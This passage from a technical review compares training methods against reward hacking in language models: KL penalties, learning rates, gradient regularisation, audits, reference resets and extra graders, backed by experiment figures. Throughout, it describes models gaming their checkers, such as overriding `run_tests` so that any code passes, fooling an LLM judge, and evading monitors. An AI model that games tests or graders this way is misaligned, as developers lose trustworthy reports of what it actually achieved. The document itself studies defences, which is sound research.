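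Sharing between prompts helps a broad exploit more than honest solutions, because the right answer differs from one prompt to the next. In the starting model, gradients from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 for a universal leak, compared with 0.03 for the correct answers. Overriding `run_tests` is a broad exploit because it works on every problem in Wong and colleagues' data set, while an honest solution needs a different program for each problem.

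Each of EleutherAI's problems accepted only its own type of exploit, so they are closer to the narrow case. A model that tried the wrong type would often have failed, and training would have made that type less likely on other problems too. This may be part of why EleutherAI saw so little hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* also suggests that the breadth of exploits could explain why earlier studies disagree, but it does not measure that breadth in a full-sized language model.

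### A learning rate can change the mix

Under the growth law, a lower learning rate only slows the pace of change. In the multiplication experiment, the learning rate also determined whether training suppressed or amplified a leak. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction, in percentage points, over ten seeds with the Adam optimiser.

| Learning rate | Each leak works on one prompt | One leak works on all prompts | Final reward with the broad leak |
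|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 1.000 |

The lowest learning rate reached almost the same reward in the same 400 steps and was the only one that reduced hacking of the broad leak. This is the clearest case of a setting that held back an exploit while barely slowing learning. The difference was larger with GRPO and sampled groups of eight. Raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 turned a 3-point fall in the hack fraction into a 62-point rise, while the final reward changed only from 0.996 to 0.998. Developers who chose the learning rate by reward alone would not have noticed the increase in hacking.

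Large steps with Adam can let a leak overtake the right answer even if the leak starts out less likely, which can never happen under exact gradient ascent on a single prompt. The hack fraction also rose at higher learning rates when the trained model was a simple table of probabilities with separate parameters for each prompt, regardless of how broad the leak was.

The learning rate also affected how much repairing the checker helped. In another test, the model had learned one leak that worked everywhere and a different narrow leak for each prompt. Developers could remove either the broad leak or all the narrow ones, and either repair fixed 64 errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the broad leak led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for removing the narrow ones. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case.

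### What a KL penalty preserves

When leaks were narrow, training without a KL penalty improved the mix of honest solutions and exploits. A penalty with β = 0.3 undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The hack fraction was 13%, so accuracy would have been about 87% if every response had passed. The other five points were lost to responses that failed, so the penalty also limited honest learning.

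The same pull toward the reference model should help when training would otherwise make the mix worse, as it did with the broad leak at higher learning rates. A KL penalty therefore improves the mix only when the reference model's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

The experiment's small scale limits what it shows about the recipes in this field. The model is roughly 40,000 times smaller than Qwen3-4B, and a response is two digits long. In a language model, the same exploit can take many forms, and training has to discover it first. The results show that parameter sharing and the learning rate can change the mix, but they don't establish the learning rate or breadth at which this would happen in a coding run.

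### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for the hack fraction to rise, which also covers prompts that share parameters. They sort responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of each group with respect to the model's parameters, p the pass rate and q the hack fraction. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then

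$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\Big].$$

The hack fraction rises whenever the bracket is positive. The bracket's last term is never negative and grows with q, because a larger share of hacks among the rewarded responses gives them more influence on the update. The other term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, as might happen when a model learns to pay attention to the test code. It is negative if learning the task makes hacks less likely relative to correct responses, as when a model that can count primes no longer needs a table of answers.

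When that term is negative, honest learning makes the exploit less common as long as the hack fraction is below a threshold. Above that threshold, the exploit's growth is self-reinforcing. The threshold moves during training, so a hack fraction that is low now may not stay low.

A model can give more correct responses even as its hack fraction rises. If the pass rate goes from 50% to 80% while the hack fraction goes from 10% to 30%, correct responses rise from 45% to 56%. If the pass rate reaches only 60% with the same increase in the hack fraction, they fall to 42%. In Moya and colleagues' simulations with simple policies, correctness improved throughout when 10% of the rewarded responses were hacks at the start. With a starting share of 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning. The reward increased in all three cases.

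### Why the checker cannot separate the two

Moya and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the policy and the checker can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The proof swaps which accepted answers count as hacks and which count as correct. In the prime-counting example, the tests accept both a program that checks divisibility and a three-entry table. If the task had instead been to store three constants, the table would be correct and the calculation would be wrong.

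The model, the tests and the random numbers are the same in both worlds, so every reward and update is the same too. A setting that makes the table rarer without making the divisibility program rarer does what the developers want in the first world, but in the second it removes correct answers and keeps the mistakes. No setting can succeed in both, and more data from the same tests would not help, because that data would also be identical.

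The researchers apply this argument to KL penalties and to penalties on the gradient of the reward. The argument also covers clipping, entropy bonuses and repeated updates, since none of them depends on which answers are correct. By the same argument, no monitor can be certain to detect hacking from the training record alone.

One objection is that the second world is absurd, because developers know they want a function that counts primes, and nearly everything they know about the task suggests that the table is wrong. The researchers accept that such knowledge removes the obstacle, and that a penalty may work well on a particular task. Their proof shows that if a KL penalty succeeds on coding problems, its success depends on something true of those problems, such as exploits being rarer than honest solutions in the reference model. It doesn't predict that the penalty will fail on them.

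### Audits of some responses

An audit supplies the missing information about whether a response that passed is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes hacks more likely, and add a correction in the opposite direction. They first remove the part of the correction that would affect the growth of the pass rate, so that the pass rate keeps growing at the same pace. At the moment the correction is applied, each percentage point it takes off the hack rate then becomes a percentage point of correct responses.

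The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that requires replacing a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. Supervised training first taught the model a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every response that passed, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

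The model in this test hacked often from the start, so even a small audit sample contained many examples. If an exploit appears once in a thousand responses, auditing a quarter of the 256 rollouts in each step would catch an example in about 6% of steps. The researchers also warn that sparse audits can make the estimated direction too noisy to rely on.

Even correct labels can fail to stop hacking. In Wong and colleagues' filtered runs, rewarding correct solutions that also overrode the grader was enough for hacking to take over. An audit that checks only whether the solution is correct would also approve those responses.

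### Betting that exploits are fragile

Ackermann and colleagues assume that exploits sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of it, while honest solutions sit on flatter ground. They therefore replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient:

$$J-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate its effect, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. On their larger mathematics runs, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

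The next table adds this method, gradient regularisation, to the comparison on GSM8K described earlier. The figures are true accuracy on test problems.

| Grader during training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

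Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases. It prevented most of the damage from the unreliable judge, and it improved accuracy even when a rule did the grading, where the KL penalty had slowed the smaller model. On these problems, it slowed exploits without slowing honest learning.

The comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation. The researchers did not tune the KL weight of 0.05 for these problems, although they did not tune γ either. They also ran gradient regularisation at a higher learning rate than the KL penalty. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

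The rule-based reward also included points for format, and the unregularised model concentrated on those at the expense of correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it concentrated on easy questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the categories hardest for the starting model fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, whereas with gradient regularisation accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

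The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, a Gaussian policy and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses. Language models don't meet these conditions. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is doubtful for mathematics, where a single wrong digit can make a solution incorrect.

The two-option model gives no reason to expect a change in the mix. There the gradient of the reward is p(1 − p), and the penalty multiplies the growth of the logit by

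$$1-2\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This slows any rewarded option, honest or not, until it reaches 50%, and speeds it up afterwards. At the γ of 0.001 used in the mathematics runs, the effect is also far below 1%. Any benefit must therefore come from how responses share the parameters of a real network. In support of this, the gradient grew in the unregularised runs when the model began to fool the judge.

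An exploit could also be flat. If a program can override its grader in many ways, the policy would still earn the reward after small changes, and gradient regularisation might even favour the exploit. Ackermann and colleagues mention this risk but did not observe it in their experiments. Moya and colleagues describe the extreme case of a checker that accepts everything, where the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect.

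### Moving the reference model

According to the formula for the optimal policy, updating the reference model during training should only weaken the KL penalty. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kR/\beta}$. A single run with a KL penalty weight of β/k would produce the same policy. By this reasoning, resetting the reference model cannot improve the mix of equally rewarded answers.

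Resetting the reference model sometimes helped when a learned reward model gave the scores. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured true quality with a larger reward model. Resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the win rate of Pythia 1B, a small open model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference with Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

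Another comparison tested a β of 0.3 with resets against a β of 0.06 without them. The two should be equivalent after five resets, and the reward model used for training scored them about equally, but the larger model scored the run with resets much higher. Gradually lowering β around a fixed reference did not match the resets either.

The paper argues that resets work by indirectly regularising the gradient. Within each stage, the gradient shrank only after the reward had stopped rising, and the reward model then became more accurate on the policy's responses. Resets therefore need long stages, which add many extra steps. They were also less reliable on a second task, instruction following. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the win rate was 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

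These results do not carry over easily to test suites, where an exploit may earn the full reward every time. In the earlier example, one reset raised an exploit's optimal share from 10% to 93%. A flatter region of the reward would not protect against an exploit that works equally well there.

### Asking other graders

Image generation offers evidence for applying the KL penalty selectively. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained an image model to render text legibly and penalised only the roughly 10% of images with the most suspicious scores. An image counted as suspicious if it ranked much higher under the training reward than under two other reward models. *GARDO* also reset the reference model from time to time.

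After 600 steps, the score for legible text was 0.92 without a penalty, 0.86 with an ordinary KL penalty and 0.91 with the selective one. A model of human preferences that was not used in training rated the images at 8.3 without a penalty, 9.9 with the ordinary one and 9.2 with the selective one, compared with 9.7 before training. The selective penalty thus kept nearly all of the legibility score reached without a penalty and somewhat more than half of the ordinary penalty's advantage in preference rating. Adding a term that rewarded variety raised the rating to 9.75. Because the method also uses resets and a larger β, the experiment does not show how much the selection alone contributed.

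This approach is not subject to the limit that Moya and colleagues proved, because the other reward models add information that the training reward lacks. For code, a second test suite written independently of the first could also add such information.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect suspicious scores using only one reward model. The method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign, and gives less weight to responses whose advantage would switch with a small change. It improved win rates in most of the paper's tests on summaries and instructions. The method has no direct equivalent for a test suite, because a test suite has no learned parameters to vary.

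### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumed difference between exploits and honest solutions | An exploit that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | exploits are rarer in the reference model | one on a problem that the reference model never solves |
| Shared parameters, no penalty | exploits work on few prompts | one that disables the tests on every problem |
| Gradient regularisation | exploits lose their reward after small changes to the policy | one that works in many forms |
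| Selective KL penalty | other graders score exploits lower | one that fools all the graders |
| Weighting by robust advantages | small changes to the reward model reverse an exploit's advantage | one that the reward model strongly prefers |
| Audits | an auditor can recognise exploits | one too rare to appear in the audited sample |

The `run_tests` exploit meets only some of these assumptions. Hacks were much rarer than honest solutions in the starting model overall, which favours a KL penalty, but they probably weren't rarer on the problems that the model never solved. The exploit worked on every problem, so shared parameters would help it spread. A second grader that ran the original tests would have exposed it immediately. It is unknown whether the exploit sits on a sharp peak of the reward, because Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation on summaries, instructions and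 mathematics but not on programs that can replace their own tests.
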